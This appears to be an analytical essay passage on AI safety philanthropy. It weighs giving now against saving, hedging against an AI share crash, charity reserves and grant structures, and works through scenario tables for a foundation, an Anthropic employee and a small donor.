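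Another reader objected that the largest funders could also anticipate this money, so they should already have moved their own grants forward until a dollar did about as much good in each year. A small donor would then gain nothing by giving early. This has happened to some extent. Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its AI safety commitments this year, partly to prepare charities for new donors. So Kaufman was right that funding would grow quickly, at least in AI safety, although the early growth came from an existing funder rather than Anthropic's staff.

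It also means that his example no longer fits the field as a whole. The same tenfold jump would take funding from over $1 billion a year to over $10 billion, roughly what all nonprofits spend on climate change, according to Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025). If funding only triples, the $100,000 in his example still does more than twice as much good this year at a risk aversion of 1, which is enough to favour giving now over an ordinary investment but much less than ninefold.

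### How much new money to expect

The most widely quoted forecast is still $40 billion a year across all causes, which Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave in his September interview with Smith. It assumes that 10% of Nan Ransohoff's estimated $370 billion is paid out each year. Stan points out that this is a modelled projection, not a commitment. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach his own organisation, since Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

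Other estimates of the total are similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Forbes expects roughly $300 billion to flow into philanthropy over the next several years. Americans gave a record $617 billion to charity in 2025, so an extra $40 billion a year would increase total US giving by only about 6%.

The 10% payout is the weakest part of the forecast. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* argues that AI donors will pay out closer to the minimum, as earlier rich donors did. New foundations also tend to start slowly. The Navigation Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency fortune of about $1 billion, made $4 million in grants in its first year and took until 2025 to pass $60 million.

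The table shows how different payouts would affect AI safety funding, starting from existing funding of $1 billion a year and using the $370 billion estimate. The shares of new giving that go to AI safety are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The last two columns show how much good a dollar would do after the new money arrives, compared with 1.00 today, if nothing else changed.

| Yearly payout | Share going to AI safety | Total AI safety funding a year | Later dollar, risk aversion 0.5 | Later dollar, risk aversion 1 |
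|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $1.9 billion | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 5% | $2.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 20% | $4.7 billion | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 20% | $8.4 billion | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Even in the first row, giving now does better than saving at 5% interest. But this comparison depends on the money arriving, and other causes are seeking it too. Fortune describes a matching campaign that has raised $2.3 million for farm animal charities. The campaign's organisers have held dinners for staff at AI companies.

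This year's spending is better evidence than any forecast. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is on track to give $2 billion across all causes this year. According to BusinessDay, it had planned to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, so it is already well beyond its plan.

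Funding may not stay at its current level. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls its extra giving to global health a "temporary surge", meant to smooth funding over time and to help create organisations that can pass on other donors' money. A charity that budgets as if such a grant will continue could run short of money when the surge ends. Coefficient Giving hasn't described its AI safety grants in this way, but it expects other donors to start funding that field too.

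The figures also overstate how fast charities are spending, because a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research (about $35 million a year) and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress (about $23 million a year).

The OpenAI Foundation could become larger than any of these funders. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $220 billion in the spring, so each $1 billion it gives away is less than half a percent of its wealth. One of its main areas is "AI resilience", which overlaps with what Coefficient Giving funds. It could more than double AI safety funding without noticeably changing its portfolio, but charities can't predict how much they will receive next year from the size of its stake in a private company.

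### Turning shares into grants before a crash

The crash argument starts from the opposite forecast, that AI shares may no longer be valuable next year. On this view, the foundation should use them to pay for research while they still are.

Like the trustee's worry about high prices, this is mostly an argument for selling. Granting the money now would protect it from a crash, but so would moving it into government bonds, which are at least as safe as a charity's bank account.

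A crash would make waiting to give worthwhile for a donor who had already sold, because other donors would have less to give and each dollar would do more good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a crash halves other donors' giving by next year, and risk aversion is 1, so that a dollar does twice as much good after a crash. Without a crash, a dollar does as much good next year as now. A small donor who sells today, earns 5% in bonds and gives next year does about 16% more good on average than one who gives today, ignoring the chance that AI makes the money useless in the meantime.

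Adding Kaufman's forecast changes the answer. If new donors would, without a crash, reduce the good a dollar does next year to 0.6 times its present level, then waiting does 22% less good than giving now. The chance of a crash would have to be above about 25% for waiting to be better. A donor who believes both arguments shouldn't add them together, because the possibility of plentiful funding is a reason to give now, while the possibility of a crash is a reason to keep some cash.

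An expected crash is therefore not enough reason to give early, even for a funder that can't sell its shares. Such a funder can't pay a charity's salaries with those shares, and many of Anthropic's shareholders can't donate theirs yet either, so they can only decide what to do with their other money. An employee with $1 million in the bank and $20 million in locked-up shares should keep more of the $1 million if they expect a crash than if they expect the shares to hold their value, because it may be all they will ever have to give.

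Donors may also change their minds. If a donor has a 10% chance each year of losing interest in AI safety, each dollar saved at 5% is worth only about 94 cents to the cause a year later. An irrevocable gift to a foundation or donor-advised fund mostly removes the risk that the donor will spend the money on something else, but someone still has to choose the grants. Donor-advised funds in the United States held more than $326 billion in fiscal year 2024, and in a typical year over a third of the accounts pay out nothing. One reader of Kaufman's post feared that busy Anthropic employees would put off deciding where to give until it was too late to matter.

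Such donors could give their money to an independent grantmaker today, let it choose the grants, and set a date by which the money must be spent. This protects against both procrastination and a change of heart. The grantmaker can still hold the money in bonds until there is something good to fund. In the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving.

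The best reason for making grants early is that some work takes years to build. A research group that starts in 2026 can have trained staff by 2028, and more money in 2028 can't make up for starting later. This would be true even if AI shares were certain to hold their value. If they might crash, the group also has to survive the crash to be useful during it. In 2022, people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups when FTX money was available. When that money disappeared, funding fell back to about its earlier level, with many more people competing for it.

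The risk of a crash in AI share prices gives a charity a stronger reason to seek early grants than it gives funders to make them. A charity can't make its donors sell their AI shares, so a grant is the only way it can secure some of that money before prices fall. It should ask early for several years of support. A grant adviser whose clients refuse to diversify is in the same position.

Chen, who also runs Manifund, shared his questions for the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week in November. AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation are exposed to AI, and he suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in it. One commenter reports that Anthropic employees seem to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, donors with no AI shares would also have less to give, and a funder who wants to help during a slowdown should hold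 its reserve in cash or government bonds.

### How much the charities can use

Giving early does little good if charities can't use the money well. At Coefficient Giving, the main limit on grantmaking is staff time. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

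So far the faster pace doesn't seem to have used up the good projects. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size between 2024 and 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Hazell, who works there, reported that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. This suggests that the team had been missing good grants because it had too few people to assess them. But Hazell's report is the funder's own judgment of recent grants, whose results will take years to appear, and it was made before spending passed $1 billion.

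How thoroughly a grantmaker should investigate depends on whether staff or money is scarcer. Suppose that 20% of grants fail after a full investigation and 30% fail after one that takes half as long. The faster method lets each grantmaker fund twice as many projects, so the number of successful grants rises by 75%, while successes per dollar fall by about 12%. That tradeoff is worthwhile when money is plentiful and grantmakers are scarce, but it would not be after a crash that left money short again.

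The number of people who can do the work is harder to increase. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and its *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for founders to start new projects. It also encourages charities to pay staff more. Higher pay helps if it attracts people from AI companies or stops good researchers from leaving for them. Otherwise, the same research just costs more.

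According to the summary in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Ransohoff's essay argues that the new money could support 100 organisations the size of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that it will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to such worries that the community could adapt once the money came, without spending years preparing. That seems too relaxed, since it takes years to develop experienced managers. If there really is too much money in two years, training grantmakers and founders in the meantime would help more than only making grants faster.

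Grantmaking standards could also slip. Young (2026) worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that donors may be returning to the loose *regranting* of 2022, in which a funder gave individuals budgets to distribute as they saw fit. Regranting quickly adds people who can choose grants, but many have little experience, and two regranters can fund the same weak project without knowing that the other had doubts.

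Lightcone Commons, a new platform that has completed its first round of grants, tries to avoid this by letting donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, which makes it easy for new donors to join but hard for charities to plan between rounds.

Money is still short in some areas, most clearly advocacy. Private foundations can't fund election campaigns and face limits on lobbying, and Anthropic's matching scheme for employees doesn't cover social welfare organisations. US law also caps what one person can give to a candidate, so a billionaire can't replace a thousand small donors. By early 2025, Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, had also stopped funding many right-leaning US think tanks and some groups abroad.

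Before this year's expansion, Coefficient Giving estimated that the projects it recommended to outside donors typically did two to five times as much good per dollar as its own marginal grants in AI safety. It was badly placed to fund many of these projects itself. A small donor may do more good by funding one of them than by giving a year earlier to a research group that large funders already support.

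Kaufman's argument is also weaker for advocacy, because it depends on new donors funding the same work later. If they avoid lobbying, a dollar for lobbying won't lose value as they arrive, and whether to give it early depends on when legislators are likely to act. The case for giving early is much stronger for technical research, where most of the new money will probably go.

### Committing money without wasting it

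A funder can commit money early without the charity having to spend it early. The simplest way is a multi-year grant. A charity with three years of funding can offer researchers secure jobs and sign a lease, which it couldn't do with three one-year grants worth the same in total. But the funder can't then move the money elsewhere if the charity disappoints or a better project appears.

A funder that pays a grant in yearly instalments should set aside the whole amount in safe assets. Suppose the hypothetical foundation promises a charity $10 million now, $10 million in a year and $10 million in two years. At 4.8% interest, it needs about $28.7 million today. If it keeps the $18.7 million for the later payments in AI shares and they halve in value, it will have about $9.3 million to cover $20 million of promises. It would have to take the rest from other charities' grants when those charities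 most needed the money.

Attaching conditions to a grant lets a funder commit more without paying for growth that doesn't happen. Resolution, a new organisation that tries to find more rigorous ways to make AI systems safe, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, which left little time to investigate, so it makes sense to wait for evidence before paying about a third of the money.

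Conditions also have drawbacks. If a grant depends on how many people the charity hires, managers may lower their standards to meet the target. The funder must also keep the money available, so a conditional $52 million can't support anyone else unless the condition fails. The best conditions are goals that both sides can check and the charity would want to achieve anyway, such as hiring a research director whom outside experts respect, or spending most of an initial computing budget on planned experiments.

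A funder could also attach the opposite condition and pay more if things go badly. For example, it could promise a charity up to $3 million if the charity's other grants fall by more than a third. The charity could then hire with some confidence, and the funder would pay only in a year when its money was unusually useful. Such a promise is worth little if the funder's own wealth is in AI shares, so a donor with safe assets is much better placed to make it.

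Grantees can spend money on computing power without hiring many people. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on AI models that help with research and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Coefficient Giving encourages charities to ask for larger computing budgets. People still have to design the experiments and check the results, so computing power relieves the shortage of researchers only to the extent that AI systems can do researchers' work.

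Computing power is a poor way to store money, though. Chips go out of date, and the same work could become much cheaper after a charity has paid for it years in advance. The charity also loses its money if the supplier goes bankrupt, which is more likely in an AI crash. The main reason to buy ahead would be fear that AI companies will outbid everyone else for chips if AI advances quickly. Most charities are safer buying computing power for experiments that are ready to run and keeping the rest of the grant in cash.

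### Runway and investment risk

*Runway* is how long a charity can operate on the money it already has. A charity that spends $6 million a year and has $9 million in the bank has 18 months of runway. If it plans to spend $6 million this year and $12 million next year, the $9 million lasts only 15 months. Charities that accept large grants to expand should therefore calculate their runway from next year's budget.

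The right size of reserve varies by charity, but we can estimate it from what the charity would have to do after a crash. It might need three months to confirm that its donors are cutting back, nine to find others, and six to shrink in an orderly way if that fails, for a total of 18 months. This doesn't seem excessive, since funding stayed tight for more than a year after FTX collapsed. A charity that gets most of its money from one AI-linked funder might want two years, while a small group that could cut its costs quickly might manage with one.

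Holding reserves does less good than making grants if money is more useful now than later. Suppose that a dollar loses 10% of its usefulness each year even after earning interest. Keeping $9 million in reserve is then equivalent to losing $900,000 of grants a year, or 15% of the charity's budget, which is a good reason not to hold much more than two years of spending. A charity that expects transformative AI within three years should also plan to run its reserve down before then, because there may be no later crisis in which to use it.

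Some donors dislike charities saving at all. In the discussion of Jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, one wrote that they would be "furious" to learn that a charity they supported was investing their money to spend later, since they could invest it themselves. This objection is fair when a charity builds up an endowment without telling its donors, but less convincing when it keeps 18 months of salaries in the bank, because a donor with AI shares may not have the money after a crash.

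A funder with safe assets could hold the reserve for several charities instead. If ten charities each spend $6 million a year, 18 months of runway for all of them takes $90 million. A funder who would rescue only the best six after a crash needs $54 million and can choose them with the latest information. Ordinary insurance works because only a few people claim at once, but an AI crash would leave all ten charities needing help together, so the funder saves money only by letting some of them close. The charities also have to trust the funder to pay.

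Who bears the investment risk depends on how the funder gives.

| Form of support | Who loses if AI shares fall before the charity spends the money |
|---|---|
| Cash paid now | Nobody, if the charity keeps it in cash or short-term bonds |
| AI shares given now | The charity, until it sells them |
| A fixed sum in dollars, paid later | The funder, unless it can no longer pay |
| A fixed number of AI shares, given later | The charity |

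A charity usually shouldn't bear this risk, because if its reserve halves it may have to lay off researchers who took years to train. A foundation can respond to the same loss by giving less for a few years. The charity should therefore sell donated shares as soon as it can, keeping cash for the next few months' bills and government bonds that mature when later bills are due.

Having several funders also helps, though less than their number might suggest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters. If a funder changes its priorities, FAR.AI is safer than Resolution, which has only one funder for now. The difference would be smaller in an AI crash, because much of the money behind those two FAR.AI funders comes from Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic.

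## Comparing the strategies for one hypothetical funder

Keeping AI shares, selling them and giving early can be compared in one example, because the value of each depends on how much good a dollar will do later. In this example, a funder has $1 billion, cares only about AI safety and can give at two dates, now and in 2030. Every input is illustrative.

The good done is impact per dollar times the square root of spending in billions of dollars. Quadrupling spending therefore doubles the good done, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 0.5.

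### The four worlds

The example treats the speed of AI progress and the price of AI shares separately. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree less about how fast AI will advance than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly groups five scenarios by the pace of AI progress and distinguishes them further by other uncertainties.

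| World in 2030 | Chance | AI shares multiply by | Diversified fund multiplies by | Impact per dollar, Case A | Impact per dollar, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, high share prices | 40% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast AI, low share prices | 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow AI, crash | 30% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow AI, steady markets | 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

Both investments multiply the money by 1.14 on average, so neither wins just by having a higher expected return.

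Case A adopts the mission-hedging premise that a dollar does three times as much good if AI progress is fast. In Case B, other AI-linked donors give more when AI shares are high and much less after a crash. If impact per dollar falls with the square root of what other donors give, the drop from 3 to 1 means they give nine times as much, and the rise from 1 to 2 after a crash means they give a quarter as much. The ninefold increase is slightly larger than the most generous funding forecast in the previous section.

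Suppose first that the funder saves everything until 2030. Each entry below is the probability of a world times the impact per dollar times the square root of the money left.

| World | Case A, AI shares | Case A, fund | Case B, AI shares | Case B, fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, high share prices | 0.4 × 3 × √2.0 = 1.70 | 0.4 × 3 × √1.4 = 1.42 | 0.4 × 1 × √2.0 = 0.57 | 0.4 × 1 × √1.4 = 0.47 |
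| Fast AI, low share prices | 0.1 × 3 × √0.5 = 0.21 | 0.1 × 3 × √1.0 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 3 × √0.5 = 0.21 | 0.1 × 3 × √1.0 = 0.30 |
| Slow AI, crash | 0.3 × 1 × √0.3 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 1 × √0.8 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 2 × √0.3 = 0.33 | 0.3 × 2 × √0.8 = 0.54 |
| Slow AI, steady markets | 0.2 × 1 × √1.0 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 1 × √1.2 = 0.22 | 0.2 × 1 × √1.0 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 1 × √1.2 = 0.22 |
| **Total** | **2.27** | **2.21** | **1.31** | **1.53** |

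AI shares do 3% better than the fund in Case A and 15% worse in Case B. Putting everything in AI shares is a better choice than putting everything in the fund only if the funder is at least 77% sure of Case A.

### How much to give now

Suppose a dollar does 2 units of good today. If the funder gives a fraction c now and invests the rest, the total good is 2 × √c + K × √(1 − c), where K is the 2030 score of the better investment. The best fraction to give now is 4/(4 + K²), by the same reasoning as in the timing formula. That is 44% in Case A, where K is 2.27, and 63% in Case B, where K is 1.53.

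For a $1 billion funder, this means giving $440 million or $630 million. Hazell expected the field's grantmakers to soon direct more than $1 billion a year, and potentially several billion, but either sum would still be large for the field. Giving it "now" would therefore probably mean giving it over the next year or two.

Choosing the wrong investment matters more than choosing the wrong pace. If Case B is true, a funder that gives 44% now and keeps the rest in the fund loses 2% of the good it could have done. If it keeps the rest in AI shares instead, it loses 9%. A funder that follows the Case B plan when Case A is true loses 3%.

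The best fraction to give now depends heavily on today's impact per dollar. If that impact is 1 instead of 2, because grantmakers have run out of good projects, the best fractions fall to 16% and 30%. If it is 3, they rise to 64% and 79%.

So far the example assumes that money will certainly still be useful in 2030, four years from now. A funder whose median estimate is that money will stay useful for seven years would put the chance of this at about 67%. If the chance is the same in all four worlds, the best fractions rise to 63% in Case A and 79% in Case B. But money is most likely to come too late when AI is fast. If it comes too late in more than about 35% of the fast worlds, and never in the slow ones, the fund also overtakes AI shares in Case A.

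### What reverses the ranking

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. "Never" means that no possible value is enough.

| Input | Value in the example | Case A: the fund overtakes if it is | Case B: AI shares overtake if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact per dollar in the fast world with high prices | 3 in A, 1 in B | Below 2.3 | Above 3.4 |
| Impact per dollar after a crash | 1 in A, 2 in B | Above 1.6 | Never |
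| AI shares' multiple in the fast world with high prices | 2.0 | Below 1.85 | Above 3.9 |
| AI shares' yearly return in every world | As above | 1.5% lower | 8% higher |
| Chance of fast AI with high prices, traded against the chance of a crash | 40% | Below 34% | Above 64% |
| Chance of fast AI with low prices, traded against fast AI with high prices | 10% | Above 14% | Never |
| Risk aversion | 0.5 | Above 0.77 | Never |

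Reversing the result takes large changes in Case B but only small ones in Case A. For example, if other donors' giving in the fast world with high prices rises by about 73%, impact per dollar there falls from 3 to 2.3, which is enough on its own to make the hedge no longer worthwhile.

The result is almost as sensitive to risk aversion. Cook and Corlouer's inputs correspond to a risk aversion of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence, on either side of the 0.77 threshold. Under Case A, a funder of technical research might therefore keep its AI shares while a funder of policy work sells them.

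The return on AI shares could also decide which strategy is better. If AI shares returned 2.6 percentage points a year less than other shares, as in Chen's model of the singularity, the fund would do better in both cases.

### Checking the inputs

*Impact per dollar.* Surveys of forecasters give some support to the threefold difference in Case A. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was roughly five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If safety grants removed a constant share of the danger, a dollar would do five times as much good with rapid progress. But grants would also have less time to work, so 2 and 3 are both reasonable guesses. AI shares are the better choice in Case A only if the figure for both fast worlds is above 1.95.

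*The chance of fast AI.* In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 47% to moderate progress, in which AI could complete coding tasks that take a person five days. The example assumes a 50% chance of fast AI, which lies between the 14% and the combined 61%. The survey ended in February, and AI has since progressed faster than many such forecasts predicted, so it makes sense to test a higher figure too. If the chance of fast AI is 70%, with the same proportions inside the fast and slow groups, AI shares lead by 2.89 to 2.70 in Case A, but the fund still leads by 1.54 to 1.41 in Case B. So even a funder who is right about AI timelines can't tell from that alone which investment to hold.

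*Fast AI with low share prices.* This could happen if the firms that control factories or distribution networks collect much of the profit from AI, instead of the companies that build the models (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). Peterson also calculates the revenue Anthropic would need within ten years to justify the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round. It would need about $1.47 trillion a year if investors want a 15% annual return and 25% of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow, or $386 billion a year with a 10% return and a 40% margin. Anthropic listed at a valuation more than 50% higher, so its shares could disappoint investors even if its models perform well. A 10% chance for this world seems low, and raising it to 14% is enough for the fund to come out ahead in Case A.

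In the example's crash, AI shares fall 70% and the fund falls 20%. The relative size of these falls looks realistic. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost almost half its value while the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, about a quarter as much, according to figures in Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The example's 30% chance of a crash is harder to defend. In the standard model, a basket of AI shares with a volatility of 40% has only a 9% chance of being down at least 70% after four years. But with a 10% chance of a crash and a 40% chance of steady markets, AI shares still do better in Case A (2.36 against 2.25) and worse in Case B (1.29 against 1.39).

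*When to diversify?* warns that a few scenarios can easily miss important features, and recommends a formula based on volatility and correlation as the default. Checking the correlation in Case A shows how much the case favours hedging. Its four worlds imply a correlation of 0.75 between AI shares and impact per dollar, compared with a 2022 estimate of about 0.3 and a guessed upper limit of 0.5. Suppose instead that fast AI led to low share prices half the time rather than one time in five, and that AI shares did better in every world by enough to keep their average return equal to the fund's. The correlation would then be 0.50, and AI shares and the fund would tie.

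A government bond that paid 4.8% a year until late 2030 would multiply the money by 1.21, more than either risky investment does on average, so the example is pessimistic about shares. Raising both risky investments' multiples by the same proportion wouldn't change which of them scores higher, but it would change how they compare with bonds, which score 2.20 in Case A and 1.65 in Case B. In Case B, bonds beat the fund unless the fund returns more than about 7% a year on average.

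### A large holder of AI shares

The hypothetical foundation, which funds only AI safety, now has 80% of its money in AI shares. The table shows its 2030 score per $1 billion saved with different splits between AI shares and bonds.

| Share in AI | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.28 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2.27 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 1.60 |
| 0% | 2.20 | 1.65 |

The foundation's current portfolio is about the best possible in Case A. But selling down to 50% would lose it less than 1% in Case A and gain it 8% in Case B, so it would have to be almost 90% sure of Case A to prefer staying at 80%. It would have to be about 71% sure of Case A to prefer 50% to 20%.

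Case A assumes an unusually good hedge and no extra money from other donors, so it is hard to justify that much confidence in it. A target of around 20% looks more sensible and is close to the 11% to 17% from the sizing formula. Reaching that target would mean selling $600 million of shares, on which a foundation would owe at most about $8 million in tax. If the foundation is one of the largest AI safety donors, its own shares also make Case B more likely for everyone else.

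The funder's giving looks too slow. At 8% a year, it would give away about 28% of its money in four years if its investments didn't change in value, while the example suggests giving 44% to 60% now, even if money is sure to stay useful. The trustees could get closer to that range by committing several hundred million dollars in multi-year grants over the next two years and keeping the promised money in bonds. They should go more slowly if they find the extra grants do much less good than the ones they already make.

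### A laboratory employee with locked-up shares

The other two funders are too small to run into diminishing returns, so only the average good that a dollar does matters to them. This table shows that average.

| What the donor does with the dollar | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it now | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Holds AI shares until 2030 | 2.84 | 1.33 |
| Holds the fund until 2030 | 2.46 | 1.58 |
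| Holds bonds until 2030 | 2.41 | 1.81 |

Suppose an Anthropic employee has $1 million in cash and 100,000 shares, most of them locked up until spring. The shares were worth $8.2 million at the close on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*) and about $12.6 million ten days later.

The employee may have more to gain from the company's donation match than from any investment decision. Canelakes reports that Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. Even the smaller match doubles a gift, while the best investment in the large funder's example beats the worst by at most 26%. The match comes in Anthropic's Class N shares, as Pollard notes, so it also adds to the AI exposure of the charity or donor-advised fund that receives it.

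The cash shouldn't go into more AI shares, because the employee's salary and other wealth already depend on one AI company. After setting aside what they need to live on, they can give the rest now or keep it in bonds. In Case B, giving now is better unless the chance of a crash is above about 46%, assuming any added probability is taken from the fast world with high prices. In Case A, saving is better if money is very likely to stay useful.

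For the shares, Case B is the more natural assumption. If Anthropic does well, thousands of colleagues will have money to give at the same time, and many care about the same causes. The four worlds also leave out one in which AI advances quickly but Anthropic falls behind a rival. Both points are reasons to sell or donate a fixed fraction at each release instead of waiting for a better price. An employee who is confident in Case A could keep a hedge by moving some of the proceeds into a basket of other AI companies.

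### A small donor without AI wealth

A teacher with $50,000 saved for AI safety has the simplest decision. In Case B, giving it all now does the most good. In Case A, AI shares do 42% better than giving now if money is certain to be useful in 2030, but giving now is better if the chance is below 70%. With a median of seven years, the chance is about 67%, so the teacher should give now in either case, provided that a dollar does 2 units of good today.

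That last condition most needs checking. A small donor who can't find a promising project could give through a grantmaker they trust, or hold bonds for a year and look again. Holding AI shares makes sense only for a donor who expects a long wait, believes Case A and can accept losing most of the money.

For gifts to lobbying, which new AI money may largely avoid, the legislative calendar matters more than this table.

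### When to review the plan

Forecasts about AI can go out of date within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 33% on a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the results came out. In the spring, experts expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

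An annual review is therefore too slow for the forecasts, though nobody needs to recalculate everything each week. The schedule below would suit the foundation. The employee could follow the same dates, but the teacher needs to check only once a year, before giving.

| When | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | AI shares as a fraction of all wealth, including those inside funds, and bond yields | Return to the target if AI is more than 10 percentage points away from it |
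| January and July | The chances of the four worlds, and whether money will still be useful in 2030 | The target and the amount to give |
| Summer 2027, after most of Anthropic's staff can sell | How much they have given to AI safety | The weight on Case A or Case B |
| Early 2028, after the co-founders can sell | The same for the co-founders | The weight on Case A or Case B |
| Every January | Whether recent grants did as much good as expected | Today's impact per dollar |

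The quarterly check matters most after a boom. Suppose the foundation has $200 million in AI shares and $800 million in bonds. If the shares double and the bonds hold their value, AI shares would make up a third of its wealth, and it would have to sell $160 million of them to return to 20%.

### Signs that should prompt an earlier change

If the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's co-founders commit billions to AI safety, the funder should put more weight on Case B, and so own fewer AI shares and give sooner to projects that the new donor is likely to fund later. A pledge without dates or recipients isn't enough to justify these changes.

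If AI companies stopped growing while their models kept improving, fast AI with low share prices would become more likely. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Two months at one company is weak evidence, but a similar pause at several companies would easily justify raising the probability of this scenario from 10% to 14%.

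*AI companies find it harder to borrow or build.* The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record on 5 November. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Such delays could slow AI and lower share prices together, as in the example's crash. AI companies' fixed costs could make the crash worse. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over about a decade, and must pay around 80% of that whether or not customers use the capacity.

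*Charities begin to lose other donors.* If several safety groups report cancelled grants, a dollar may do much more good now than the plan assumed. The funder should make grants earlier and pay for them from its bonds first, so that it doesn't have to sell shares at low prices.

A change in share prices alone shouldn't change the funder's view of how fast AI is advancing. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A funder who took that rise as evidence of faster AI would have misread the day's news.
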